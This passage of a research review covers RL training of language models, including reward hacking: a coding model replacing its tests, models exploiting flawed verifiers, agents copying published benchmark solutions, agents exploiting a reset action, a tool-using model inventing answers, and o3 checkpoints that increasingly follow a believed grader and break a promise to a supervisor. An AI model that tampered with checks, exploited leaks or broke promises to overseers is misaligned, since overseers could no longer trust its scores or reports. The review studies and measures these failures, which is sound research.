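Training in a second environment could still reduce a model's performance in environments it had never trained in. A model trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 on WebShop, but 23.0 after further training in BabyAI. Models trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft than models trained in the opposite order.

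### Larger losses in another study

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) got more discouraging results with Llama-3.1-8B. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. Llama almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld at first, so they prepared two better starting models. They trained one with 20 reinforcement learning updates in WebShop, and the other on recorded attempts in WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, including expert solutions for ScienceWorld.

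Liu and colleagues then trained each model further in a single environment. The model that had learned from recordings got worse in all 12 tests in other environments. For the model with the 20 WebShop updates, the success rate in WebShop fell from 34.4 per cent to about 15 per cent after training in either ALFWorld or Sokoban.

This fall is forgetting, since the model had learned its WebShop skill in those 20 updates. Xi and colleagues trained their models in the first environment until the models stopped improving, and a skill that has only begun to form may be easier to overwrite. The two studies also measured from different baselines. An untrained model can improve in every environment by learning to issue one well-formed command at a time. Liu and colleagues' starting models had probably learned this already, so further training could improve them less in other environments. Neither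 explanation has been tested directly, and the studies also used different model families.

The recordings helped preserve performance in the environments they covered. Training in Sokoban cut success in WebShop by 56 per cent in the model without recordings and by 11 per cent in the model with them. But the recordings did not include Sokoban, and after training in WebShop or ALFWorld, the model with recordings lost about a third of its Sokoban success rate, while the other model improved slightly.

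### Which training environments do less damage

Liu and colleagues ranked the environments by how well a model trained in each one did in the others. For the model with recordings, ScienceWorld came first, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Realism was evidently not the reason, since an abstract box puzzle beat a simulated household. They point to two other properties:

- The amount of text the agent has to read at each step. Sokoban and WebShop descriptions averaged about 3,100 characters, ScienceWorld's about 2,900 and ALFWorld's about 1,600.
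- The amount of planning the tasks need, measured by the average number of steps per attempt, with failures counted as 50. Sokoban and ScienceWorld averaged about 44 steps, ALFWorld 42 and WebShop 34.

Four environments are too few to establish either pattern, and the difference between 42 and 44 steps is small. So the researchers tested the effect of text length directly. In about half of the practice attempts, they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the description and left the task, the commands and the reward unchanged. Any consistent difference in the results must come from the added text.

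Training with the extra text led to more success in other environments than ordinary training in 11 of 15 comparisons, less in three and the same in one. For example, the model with recordings succeeded in ALFWorld 17.0 per cent of the time after ordinary training in WebShop, and 25.8 per cent after training with the extra text. Most of the models still did worse than they had before the training.

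The irrelevant text may have worked by making it harder to rely on the exact form of a description, much as varied levels make it harder for a game-playing agent to memorise. However, one of the suggested additions is a monitor in the simulated house that displays a random page from WebShop, so WebShop would no longer be completely unfamiliar to a model trained with that addition. The experiment also did not test the effect of planning, because Liu and colleagues could not make a task longer without changing the task itself.

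### Tools with new names and new rules

Moving to a new environment changes many things at once, but Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed them mostly one at a time in OpenAgent, a set of tests in which Qwen2.5-7B uses 12 tools to answer questions about places in Beijing. Made-up names and telephone numbers prevent it from answering from memory. One copy of the model learned by imitating worked solutions (supervised training). Another learned through GRPO, with 80 per cent of the reward for a correct answer and 20 per cent for correct formatting.

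The table gives the percentage of the 880 test questions that each copy answered correctly. Where the researchers repeated a test with different tools, it gives the average.

| Change | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 82 |
| A tool gets a random name | 86 | 65 |
| A tool keeps its name, but its description rules out the old use | 69 | 50 |
| A ticket discount changes | 92 | 73 |
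| A tool fails and the error message names a replacement | 89 | 57 |
| A tool fails and the error message gives no advice | 68 | 55 |
| A tool returns nothing | 63 | 55 |
| Tools depend on each other in the reverse order | 44 | 40 |
| The questions and tools concern medical registration | 88 | 59 |
| The question has different wording | 75 | 78 |
| The question is buried in irrelevant text | 61 | 75 |

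Many questions did not need the tool that had changed, so these averages understate how often the models failed when it mattered.

The supervised model tended to continue as if nothing had changed. In one case, the distance tool returned a message that its mode setting now had to be 3. The model trained by reinforcement learning repeated the call with a 3, while the supervised model made up a meaning for the 3 and looked up the owner of a telephone number. The supervised model also relied more on the names of tools than on their descriptions.

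Reinforcement learning produced a different failure, which was clearest when a question had become impossible to answer because an essential tool had broken and had no substitute. The model often wrote that the tool seemed to be unavailable and then made up an answer. Every question in its training had been answerable, so it had never been rewarded for refusing. The model that Che and colleagues trained on trivia had the opposite problem, because declining was the safe choice there.

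The supervised model almost never refused either. When a tool was broken and had no substitute, it refused 0.2 per cent of the time, down from 12.2 per cent before training. It usually answered without mentioning the error.

Lv and colleagues attribute most of the differences between the two copies to the training methods. But the copies also had different experiences during training. One learned from worked solutions that contained only successful tool calls, while the other ran into errors whenever it made a bad call during practice. The results of the researchers' own remedy suggest that this difference matters a great deal. They altered 30 per cent of the supervised examples to include errors, renamed tools and impossible questions. The model trained on these examples refused 99.6 per cent of the time when an essential tool had broken. When a familiar tool's description ruled out its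 old use, accuracy fell by only 4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent before the remedy.

Neither copy coped well when the tools had to be used in a new order. For instance, if finding a place's telephone number used to require its coordinates, the new tools might require the number first. The tool descriptions explained this, but both models often followed the order they had learned and could not reliably plan another, even though each step was simple. Reinforcement learning also didn't help with long-winded questions, on which the supervised model did better by 14 points.

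### Searching the web because of a label

The OpenAgent models failed when something familiar changed, but a model can also fail when something familiar appears in the wrong place. In *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B learned to answer 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, with web search and a Python interpreter available throughout. In one run, every factual question began with a label that looked like a reference to a web index. The label contained no information about whether a search was needed, but it appeared only on questions where searching tended to help.

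The researchers then put the label on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the model searched the web on 40.1 per cent of problems with the label and 0.9 per cent without it. On harder problems, the rates were 22.6 and 2.7 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed in either case, so anyone who checked only the final answers would have missed the habit. Training did not remove it because a correct answer earned full reward even after many pointless searches.

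Adding labels that suggested computer code to the mathematics problems in training did not make the model use Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model never got much better at the mathematics. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45 to 75 per cent on factual questions but stayed below about 50 per cent on mathematics. They also put the code labels on the factual questions, which increased needless searches by at most 3.5 points. A label therefore seems to trigger the use of a tool when the model is learning to use that tool well and the label's meaning fits it. The evidence for the first condition is weak, because it comes from one tool that the model learned to use and one that it did not, with a single run for each label.

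The trigger also depends on how consistently the cue appears with the tool. In this test, the cue was an instruction to put the final answer between tags.

| Share of training questions with the cue that were factual | Increase in searches on hard mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points |
| 90% | 12.1 |
| 80% | 11.7 |
| 70% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 |

The effect disappears between 80 and 70 per cent, at least for this cue and after 30 updates. In CoinRun, far fewer exceptions were enough to weaken a shortcut, because the agent lost reward whenever it ignored a moved coin. A reward for correct answers does not penalize needless searches, so exceptions to the pattern do less to discourage them.

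To discourage needless searches, Yang and colleagues had another model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every unnecessary one. A correct answer therefore earned 0.5 after one unnecessary search and nothing after two. With this reward, the label raised the search rate on mathematics by no more than 0.3 points, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. However, they report these results only for mathematics, where a model that searched too rarely on all kinds of questions would look equally good. The same test on factual questions is needed to show that the model still searches when it should.

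### Gains from finishing in time

A score can also depend on how much a model is allowed to write. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and an attempt scores zero if the model reaches the limit before answering. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) examined how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from finishing within the limit. It compared 20 released models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, with the models they were trained from.

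If f is the share of attempts that finish and p is the share of finished attempts that are right, the score is f × p. A change in the score then splits into two parts:

finishing = (f_after − f_before) × p_after
reliability = f_before × (p_after − p_before)

Suppose a model finishes half of its attempts and gets 60 per cent of those right, for a score of 30 per cent. After training, it finishes 80 per cent and gets 65 per cent of those right, for a score of 52 per cent. Of the 22 points gained, 19.5 come from finishing more attempts and 2.5 from greater reliability on the attempts it finishes. Yang also separates a third part, called reach, which covers problems that one model solves and the other gets wrong in all eight finished attempts.

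With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, whether the models finished their answers accounted for 82 per cent of the change in scores, counting both gains and losses. The starting models were already capable of much of the performance they lacked at these limits. Yang selected problems on which training had improved both finishing and the score at the 4,000-token limit. At that limit, the starting models scored 44 per cent on these problems and the trained models scored 68 per cent. The starting models scored 80 per cent when they could write 64,000 tokens.

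The result is different at the limits the developers had used in training. Sixteen of the 20 models were trained from models that already finished at least 93 per cent of their physics answers within that limit. On average, these sixteen gained 3.2 points on physics from greater reliability and 0.2 from finishing more answers. The other four gained 7.8 points from finishing more answers and 0.2 from reliability. These gains are a form of transfer, because the models had trained mainly on mathematics.

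Few problems were within reach only after training, in any of the tests. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved and judged five to be genuine cases. The starting model could solve most of the others with more attempts. However, the rule for counting these cases is strict, because it excludes any problem on which the starting model left even one of its eight attempts unfinished.

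Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics and tested it on problems it had not practised. Its score rose from 16 to 26 per cent. The gain came from finishing more of the problems, while its reliability stayed about the same. After training, the model used words such as "wait" and "actually" half as often as before.

A tight limit can also create apparent losses. Three models that had learned to write longer answers did worse on physics than their starting models when both were limited to 16,000 tokens, but not at the longer limits used in their training. Limits on the number of actions may affect agents in the same way. Xi and colleagues stopped every test after 20 turns, and training on easy BabyAI tasks reduced the smaller model's average in BabyAI from 10.8 turns to 4.2. Some of the modest gains in unfamiliar environments could therefore come from wasting fewer turns. Repeating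 the tests with a much higher limit would show how much of the gains this explains.

### From small models to frontier models

The agents in these experiments had between 3 and 8 billion weights, and most learned from a single environment or a narrow set of tasks. Their advantage is that researchers can retrain them with one thing changed. Liu and colleagues could therefore conclude that irrelevant text improved transfer, and Yang and colleagues could trace needless searches to a label. Outsiders cannot run such experiments on how a frontier model is trained.

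Some of the causes should apply to models of any size. A reward that ignores needless searches does not discourage them in a large model any more than in a small one, and if refusing is never rewarded, training does not encourage a model to learn when to refuse. A larger model might not develop the same behaviors, however, because it may start out with better ones.

The sizes of the effects are a poor guide to frontier models, and even their direction may not hold. Xi and colleagues tested two models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, in environments other than the one they were trained in. In 6 of the 20 pairings of training and test environments, one model improved and the other got worse. If results can reverse between models of these sizes, there is little basis for extending them to much larger ones. Developers also train frontier models in many environments, so a new one is less likely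 to be unfamiliar in every respect. When Xi and colleagues trained on all five of their environments together, they got good scores in each, but they had no unfamiliar environment left in which to test the result.

All of these studies also used tasks whose answers or outcomes a program or another model could check, but much of the work people give to frontier models has no such check.

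## Performance after a loophole in the reward is closed

When developers fix a verifier that a model has been exploiting, the model's score usually drops. The model may never have learned the task, or it may have learned the task and then lost the ability while practising the exploit. It may also still have the ability, which the exploit had made unnecessary.

Testing the same frozen model again with the loophole closed can reveal a skill that the model had but wasn't using. The speed of retraining helps distinguish a skill the model lost from one it never learned. Many experiments on reward hacking include neither test, so a low score on the intended task could mean that the skill was unused, lost or never learned.

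### Lists in place of rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,000 puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, states which trains go east and which go west, and asks for a rule that explains the difference. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. But a verifier that checks only whether each train gets the right direction will also accept the list "train0 goes east, train1 goes west".

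The researchers detected such lists by renaming the objects in the puzzle and checking the model's original answer against the renamed version. For example, train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but the car is still red. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it mentions a train that no longer exists. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one. Since the test needs only the model's answer, outsiders can apply it to commercial models. It also catches lists disguised as rules, such as a rule that names every eastbound train's car.

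OpenAI's GPT-5 mini lets users choose how much it reasons before answering. With more reasoning, it produced more shortcuts and also found more real rules:

| Reasoning effort | Shortcuts in all 1,000 puzzles | Shortcuts in the hardest 250 | Real rules found in the hardest 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| Medium | 32 | 18 | 23% |
| High | 84 | 59 | 44% |

(The paper's own breakdown of the 84 by difficulty adds up to 83.)

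The extra shortcuts therefore did not reduce rule-finding overall. Helff and colleagues suggest that larger models fall back on a list when a puzzle is too hard for them. If so, closing the loophole would lower GPT-5 mini's score without showing any loss of skill. But the renaming test cannot confirm this, because it only checks an answer the model has already given. Confirming it would require giving the model those 84 puzzles again, with a warning that lists will fail, and counting how many it solves. The smaller GPT-5 nano produced shortcuts on 184 of the hardest 250 puzzles and real rules on only 3 per cent, so it probably could not solve most of them.

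None of the models trained without RLVR produced a shortcut, but neither did two of the open models trained with it, Olmo-3 7B and 32B. Olmo-3.1 32B, which had a longer run of the same training, produced 13. The comparison between models trained with and without RLVR is further weakened because the training methods of the commercial models are presumed.

Two training runs give better evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model for about 500 updates each, changing only the verifier. The verifier scored one copy on the original puzzles and the other on the renamed ones, with a maximum reward of 10. The first copy's scores on the two checks rose together until about update 250. Then its score on the original check kept rising while its score on the renamed check levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. The second copy showed almost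 no gap. The flawed verifier seems to have stopped the first copy from getting better at finding rules, without making it worse.

### A coding model that replaced its tests

Some loopholes let a model interfere with the check itself. In one experiment, researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site. A flaw in the set-up let a submitted program replace the tests with its own. The instructions named the testing function but did not mention that a program could replace it. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09 per cent of its answers. It found the loophole after 80 to 100 of the 200 training updates.

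By then, about 79 per cent of the model's answers to a separate set of problems passed only the tests it had written itself. Another 14 per cent were correct but replaced the tests anyway, so between 14 and 21 per cent of its answers were correct overall. Copies of the model trained on the same problems without the flaw almost never tampered with the tests.

Near the end of some runs, correct solutions that replaced their tests became rarer, and wrong solutions that replaced them became more common. The model may have lost some of its ability to solve the problems, which the reward allows because a program that replaces its tests earns full marks whether or not it is correct. The model may instead have kept the ability and stopped using it. Giving the same frozen model the same problems with tests it cannot replace, and telling it that it cannot replace them, would help separate the two explanations.

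The researchers tested ways to keep the model from learning to tamper. When the training program used a perfect detector to penalise every tampered answer, tampering stayed near zero, and the model solved more problems than a copy trained without the loophole. When the program discarded those answers instead, tampering rose gradually to 0.9 per cent. Discarding an answer removes its reward but does not discourage similar behaviour, such as replacing the tests in an otherwise correct program.

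Phi-4-mini, another small model, went further in a LeetCode experiment by Wu and colleagues. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, reports that 99.9 per cent of the model's answers exploited the evaluator and 1.2 per cent of its programs were correct. The model's early attempts at tampering failed and it mostly stopped trying, but it later tried again and succeeded. This happened most readily when honest solutions earned little reward.

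Wu and colleagues found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied the exploit. When they gave less credit during training to answers with this pattern, exploitation fell to 24.9 per cent and correct programs rose to 12 per cent. Suppressing the pattern only while the model was answering reduced exploitation to 72.3 per cent. Much of the exploitation evidently did not depend on the pattern, and a low rate of correct answers during suppression would not prove that the model had lost its programming skill.

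### Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger

A verifier can make mistakes even when no one can tamper with it, and some mistakes do far more harm than others. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the true answer. They deliberately added mistakes to an accurate verifier and trained models for 500 updates. Some mistakes were random, and others were systematic, meaning they depended on something in the model's answer, such as a particular word.

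The table shows the percentage of new sums each model solved in one attempt, followed by the percentage it solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.6 / 86.2 | 16.2 / 75.8 |
| Accurate | 85.6 / 91.0 | 93.5 / 96.2 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2 / 89.2 | 87.4 / 92.8 |
| Rejects half of all right answers at random | 84.1 / 89.4 | 80.0 / 87.0 |
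| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 / 87.4 | 54.3 / 70.4 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 / 90.0 | 54.3 / 82.6 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 / 4.0 | 2.0 / 21.2 |

The 85.6 and 0.6 per cent figures for Qwen come from separate runs, so no model fell from one to the other. The model that ended at 0.6 per cent started at 20.6. The flawed verifier therefore lowered its performance by 20 points and prevented a gain of 65.

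Random verifier mistakes mostly delayed learning, because a right answer was still more likely to earn the reward than a wrong one. At the end of training, however, OLMo still scored noticeably lower with randomly rejected answers than with an accurate verifier. Systematic rejections did little lasting harm. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to do its calculations in Chinese, and OLMo learned to evade the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

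Systematically accepting wrong answers was worse. With the verifier that tolerated small errors, almost every answer earned the reward by about update 50. The advantages then vanished and learning stopped, as in the majority-vote training described earlier, so the model plateaued below the result of accurate training.

Whether a model reaches a plateau or collapses depends on the behaviour that comes with the exploit. The models trained with "Certainly" started with the word and then usually worked through the sum correctly. The models trained with "python" instead wrote code and made up its output, so the reward reinforced a way of answering that gets sums wrong.

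Egashira and colleagues measure this connection with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A* over the answers that contain t

Here A* is the advantage an answer would have if the verifier were accurate. Suppose a model gives two right answers and two wrong ones, so that the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the trigger appears only in the two right answers, C is +1. If it appears in one right answer and both wrong ones, C is −1/3. The researchers calculated C for many three-word phrases in the starting model's answers, then trained a separate copy of OLMo with each phrase as the trigger. Four examples:

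| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | C | Reward from an accurate verifier after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

Rewarding frequent phrases that accompanied wrong answers led to collapse. One such phrase, "Reason step by", came from the instructions, and the model learned to repeat the instructions instead of answering. Rewarding rare ones did little harm, because correct answers also earned reward and the phrases disappeared before the model learned to exploit them. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 never wrote "python" in training, so the flaw in the reward had no effect on it.

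A verifier's error rate before training therefore poorly predicts how much it will harm training. In one comparison, the researchers changed the verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer so that it accepted them on one side only. The new verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it gave worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because the model learned to aim too high or too low.

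The results for 16 attempts help to separate the kinds of loss. Lucky guesses are rare on these sums, so a model that succeeds once in 16 attempts can probably do the sum. Qwen's starting model already solved 86 per cent of them within 16 attempts, and accurate training mostly made it more reliable. The "Certainly" version solved 90 per cent, which suggests it had the same skill as the accurately trained version but used it less consistently. The "python" version solved only 4 per cent, so its old skill had become practically inaccessible, at least under ordinary sampling. A further test would be to write the first step of an ordinary calculation for this model and let it continue, much as Che and colleagues forced their trivia model to answer. If it then got the sum right, the training would have made the skill harder to elicit without erasing it.

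*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) allows a similar calculation on a different task, where a model could satisfy a flawed verifier by padding its answers. The starting model had a true score of 0.731. After 150 updates with the flawed verifier, the reported score was 0.940, but the true score had dropped to 0.667. Training with an exact verifier raised the true score to an average of 0.871. The model trained with the flawed verifier therefore ended 0.204 below that average, a gap made up of a 0.064 loss from its starting score and a missed gain of 0.140. The test set had only 96 items and the exact verifier's average comes from two runs, so the 0.064 figure is uncertain.

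Not every loophole does such damage. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe training on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. The flaw added about 8 points to the training reward but hardly changed accuracy on other problems, and the share of wrong programs that earned reward did not grow over 800 updates. From the survey as a whole, they conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Their evidence covers a narrow range of models and tasks, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

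### Agents that can reset their needs

Some designers hope to avoid reward hacking by capping what an agent can gain from an exploit. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with agents that have needs, loosely modelled on hunger. In a small grid world, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also has three needs, for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors. Each need h lies between 0 and 1 and usually grows with time. The total discomfort and the reward for reducing it are

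D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²
r = D(before) − D(after)

Each need starts at 0.5, so D starts at 0.75. When the rewards for a whole run are added up, the intermediate values cancel, leaving D at the start minus D at the end. So the agent cannot collect more than 0.75 from its needs, however it behaves. Reaching the goal earns up to 1 more.

Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. An ideal agent should still complete the task, because on each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, pressing reset once or twice and then going to the goal earned at least 1.46, about twice the most that an agent could earn without reaching the goal. Yet only 2 of 80 PPO agents learned the task when they could use the reset, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second game, 0 of 20 learned the task with the reset, compared with 20 of 20 without it.

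The loophole kept most of these agents from learning the task, so they had no skill to abandon for the reset button. Of the 77 agents that reached the goal at some point and later failed, only 7 had partly learned to reach it, according to the training logs. The other 70 had reached it by chance. At the end of training, they still chose their actions almost at random, often picking up the key but seldom opening the door.

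With −D as the potential, the need-based reward closely resembles the shaping reward that Ng, Harada and Russell proved leaves the best policy unchanged. These agents never found the best policy, however, so the theorem does not cover their behaviour. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that pressing reset at random already brings in most of the available relief. In a replay, the trained agents collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum. Frequent small rewards for pressing the button at the right moment may then have drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

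A penalty for each press solved the problem if it was large enough. Metoyer trained new groups of 20 agents with different penalties:

| Penalty per press | Agents that learned the task | Average success over all of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 60% |
| 1 | 20 | 82% |
| No reset action | 20 | 90% |

The result for 0.1 surprised Metoyer, who had predicted that about 3 of the 20 would learn the task. The lower average success shows that the button still slowed learning even when it no longer prevented it. Without any need-based reward, 11 of 20 agents learned the task, so the needs considerably helped agents that had no reset button and hindered agents that could press one without penalty.

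Choosing a reward by how well agents learned with it did not protect it from shortcuts. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), Metoyer had a program try 240 need-based rewards and keep those that helped agents learn most. With one of the rewards it kept, 20 of 20 agents learned the key-and-door task, but only 4 of 20 did once Metoyer added a free reset. The search had never included a reset, so it could not select for rewards that would withstand one.

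### Benchmarks run again without the answers

Scores for finished models can rest on loopholes too, but benchmark maintainers can often close the loophole and run the same frozen model again.

SWE-Bench Pro is a widely used set of 731 tasks in which an agent has to fix or extend a real piece of software, and hidden tests check the result. Because the software is public, the original developers' solution is often available too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model copied the published solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. When access to the hosting site was blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, so it could do the work itself on about two-thirds of the tasks where it had copied.

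The other 114 tasks do not all reflect missing skill, because a model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, and many of the benchmark's tasks were faulty. Dan and colleagues found 141 tasks whose hidden tests required something the instructions never mentioned. An agent can pass such tests by copying the official solution, but may fail them even if it follows the instructions perfectly. Still, chance alone cannot explain drops of this size. In a separate repair of the same benchmark, blocking the leaks turned 186 of another evaluation's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes.

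Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 tasks and blocked the agents' network access to everything except the model itself. They also began grading each solution in a fresh copy of the software, because some agents had altered other files that affected the result. On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 per cent and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2 per cent. The agents are therefore highly skilled at these tasks even without the loopholes, although a model may remember a published solution from its training data, which blocking the network cannot prevent.

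How often models exploit such leaks has changed quickly. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, had language models judge 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks, and counted an exploit only if there was evidence that it was deliberate and affected the grade. On matched tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a confirmed exploit was:

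| Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The recent fall in exploit use came with only a small drop in passes. GPT-6 Astra passed only 8 fewer of these tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used an exploit on 71. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer than Fable 5, which had used an exploit on 12 of those 13. Among the 36 tasks that both Claude models passed, Fable 5 had used an exploit on 24 and Fable 5.1 on 4, so Fable 5.1 solved, without an exploit, at least 20 tasks on which Fable 5 had used one.

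These comparisons between models cannot show what Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol could have done honestly. They also do not prove that the newer models are better behaved, because the agents did not all have the same access to the network or to the software's history, and some of the newer ones may have had fewer leaks to exploit.

Luo and colleagues also repaired three tasks and ran agents on them again. On one SWE-Bench Pro task, Opus 4.7 had looked up the solution in the software's history. After the repair, it solved the task by itself, so it had the skill but had not used it. The second task required a technical description of an industrial robot, and three models had found an existing one online. With the network blocked, each model made three attempts, and only Fable 5 succeeded, once. One of the failing models scored between 0.93 and 0.97 out of 1 on all three attempts, just short of a pass,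 so counting only passes would greatly understate its remaining skill.

In the third task, the researchers blocked the route an agent had used to reach the protected material and confirmed that the same commands no longer worked. But another copy was still on the machine, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts. After the researchers removed that copy, one of four attempts passed, and none reached the protected material. If they had tested the repair only by repeating the old commands, they could have mistaken a second exploit for honest skill.

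### Training again with a repaired reward

When a frozen model fails without its loophole, developers will want to know whether further training can restore the skill. Most of the available evidence comes from new models trained with a repaired reward, so it tests the repair rather than whether a model that learned the loophole can recover. For example, the agents penalized 0.1 for resetting their needs had never trained in a setting where they could reset without a penalty.

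The same is true of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses feedback to learn a correction to a flawed reward. Agents trained from scratch with the corrected rewards did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose simulation, performance deteriorated when training continued for much longer than the original repair had taken. Evidently, a repaired reward can still contain flaws that agents find only with longer training.

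Egashira and colleagues came closer to repairing a model during training by replacing the flawed verifier with an accurate one for some of the updates. Using the accurate verifier once every ten updates was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required an accurate verdict on every second update. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. A model can therefore perform well with a repaired verifier and still have the exploit, so a developer has to reopen the loophole to test whether the exploit is gone.

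One of their runs did recover after it had begun to collapse. In that run, the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80 per cent of the time. Qwen's accuracy at first fell much as before, then began to rise after about 100 updates and levelled off below what training with an accurate verifier achieved. Recovery was probably possible because a right answer always earned a reward of 1, while a wrong one containing "python" earned 0.8 on average.

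That run gives a rough idea of how fast a damaged skill can return, but its reward was flawed throughout and the collapse was incomplete. A proper measurement would start from the Qwen model that ended at 0.6 per cent, train it with the accurate verifier, and compare it with the original model, which started at 20.6 per cent. If the damaged model caught up within a few dozen updates, most of its arithmetic skill must have survived. Relearning might also never start, because a model that is right once in about 170 attempts will rarely produce a right answer for GRPO to reinforce.

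## Models that act on what they believe is rewarded

The small models that learned to write "python" in their sums did not need to know that a verifier existed. A more capable model can infer that its answers are being scored, guess what the grader rewards and answer accordingly. Such a model may work hard only because it believes a grader is present. A sentence in its instructions might then change how much of its skill it uses, even if its weights still hold everything it learned in training.

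Ordinary test scores cannot show whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that does what its developers intend gives the same answers as one that does what it expects the grader to reward. Reading the model's written reasoning helps only partly, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. A better test is to change the model's belief about what is rewarded and see whether its behaviour changes too.

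### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published a method for testing whether models act on what they believe is rewarded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers to give them beliefs about what the grader rewarded. The documents never described an AI acting on those beliefs, so the model could not just imitate an example. A model that was simply told what the grader wanted might not believe it or might recognise a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

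Changing only a model's belief about what the grader rewards is not enough to show why its behaviour changes. If a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and starts to write them, it may be doing so to please the grader or because it has inferred that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree, and started using them.

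The researchers therefore set the grader against a rival. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and another copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, one that always follows users has a gap of −1, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0.

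To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. The method also distinguished the original model from a version that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, which had learned to pass by altering the tests. That version's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. In a similar comparison of original and trained versions of Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

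### What changed while o3 was training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether it was set against that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The differences in influence among those three changed much less, so the model had not simply become more obedient to authority. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

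Another test made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

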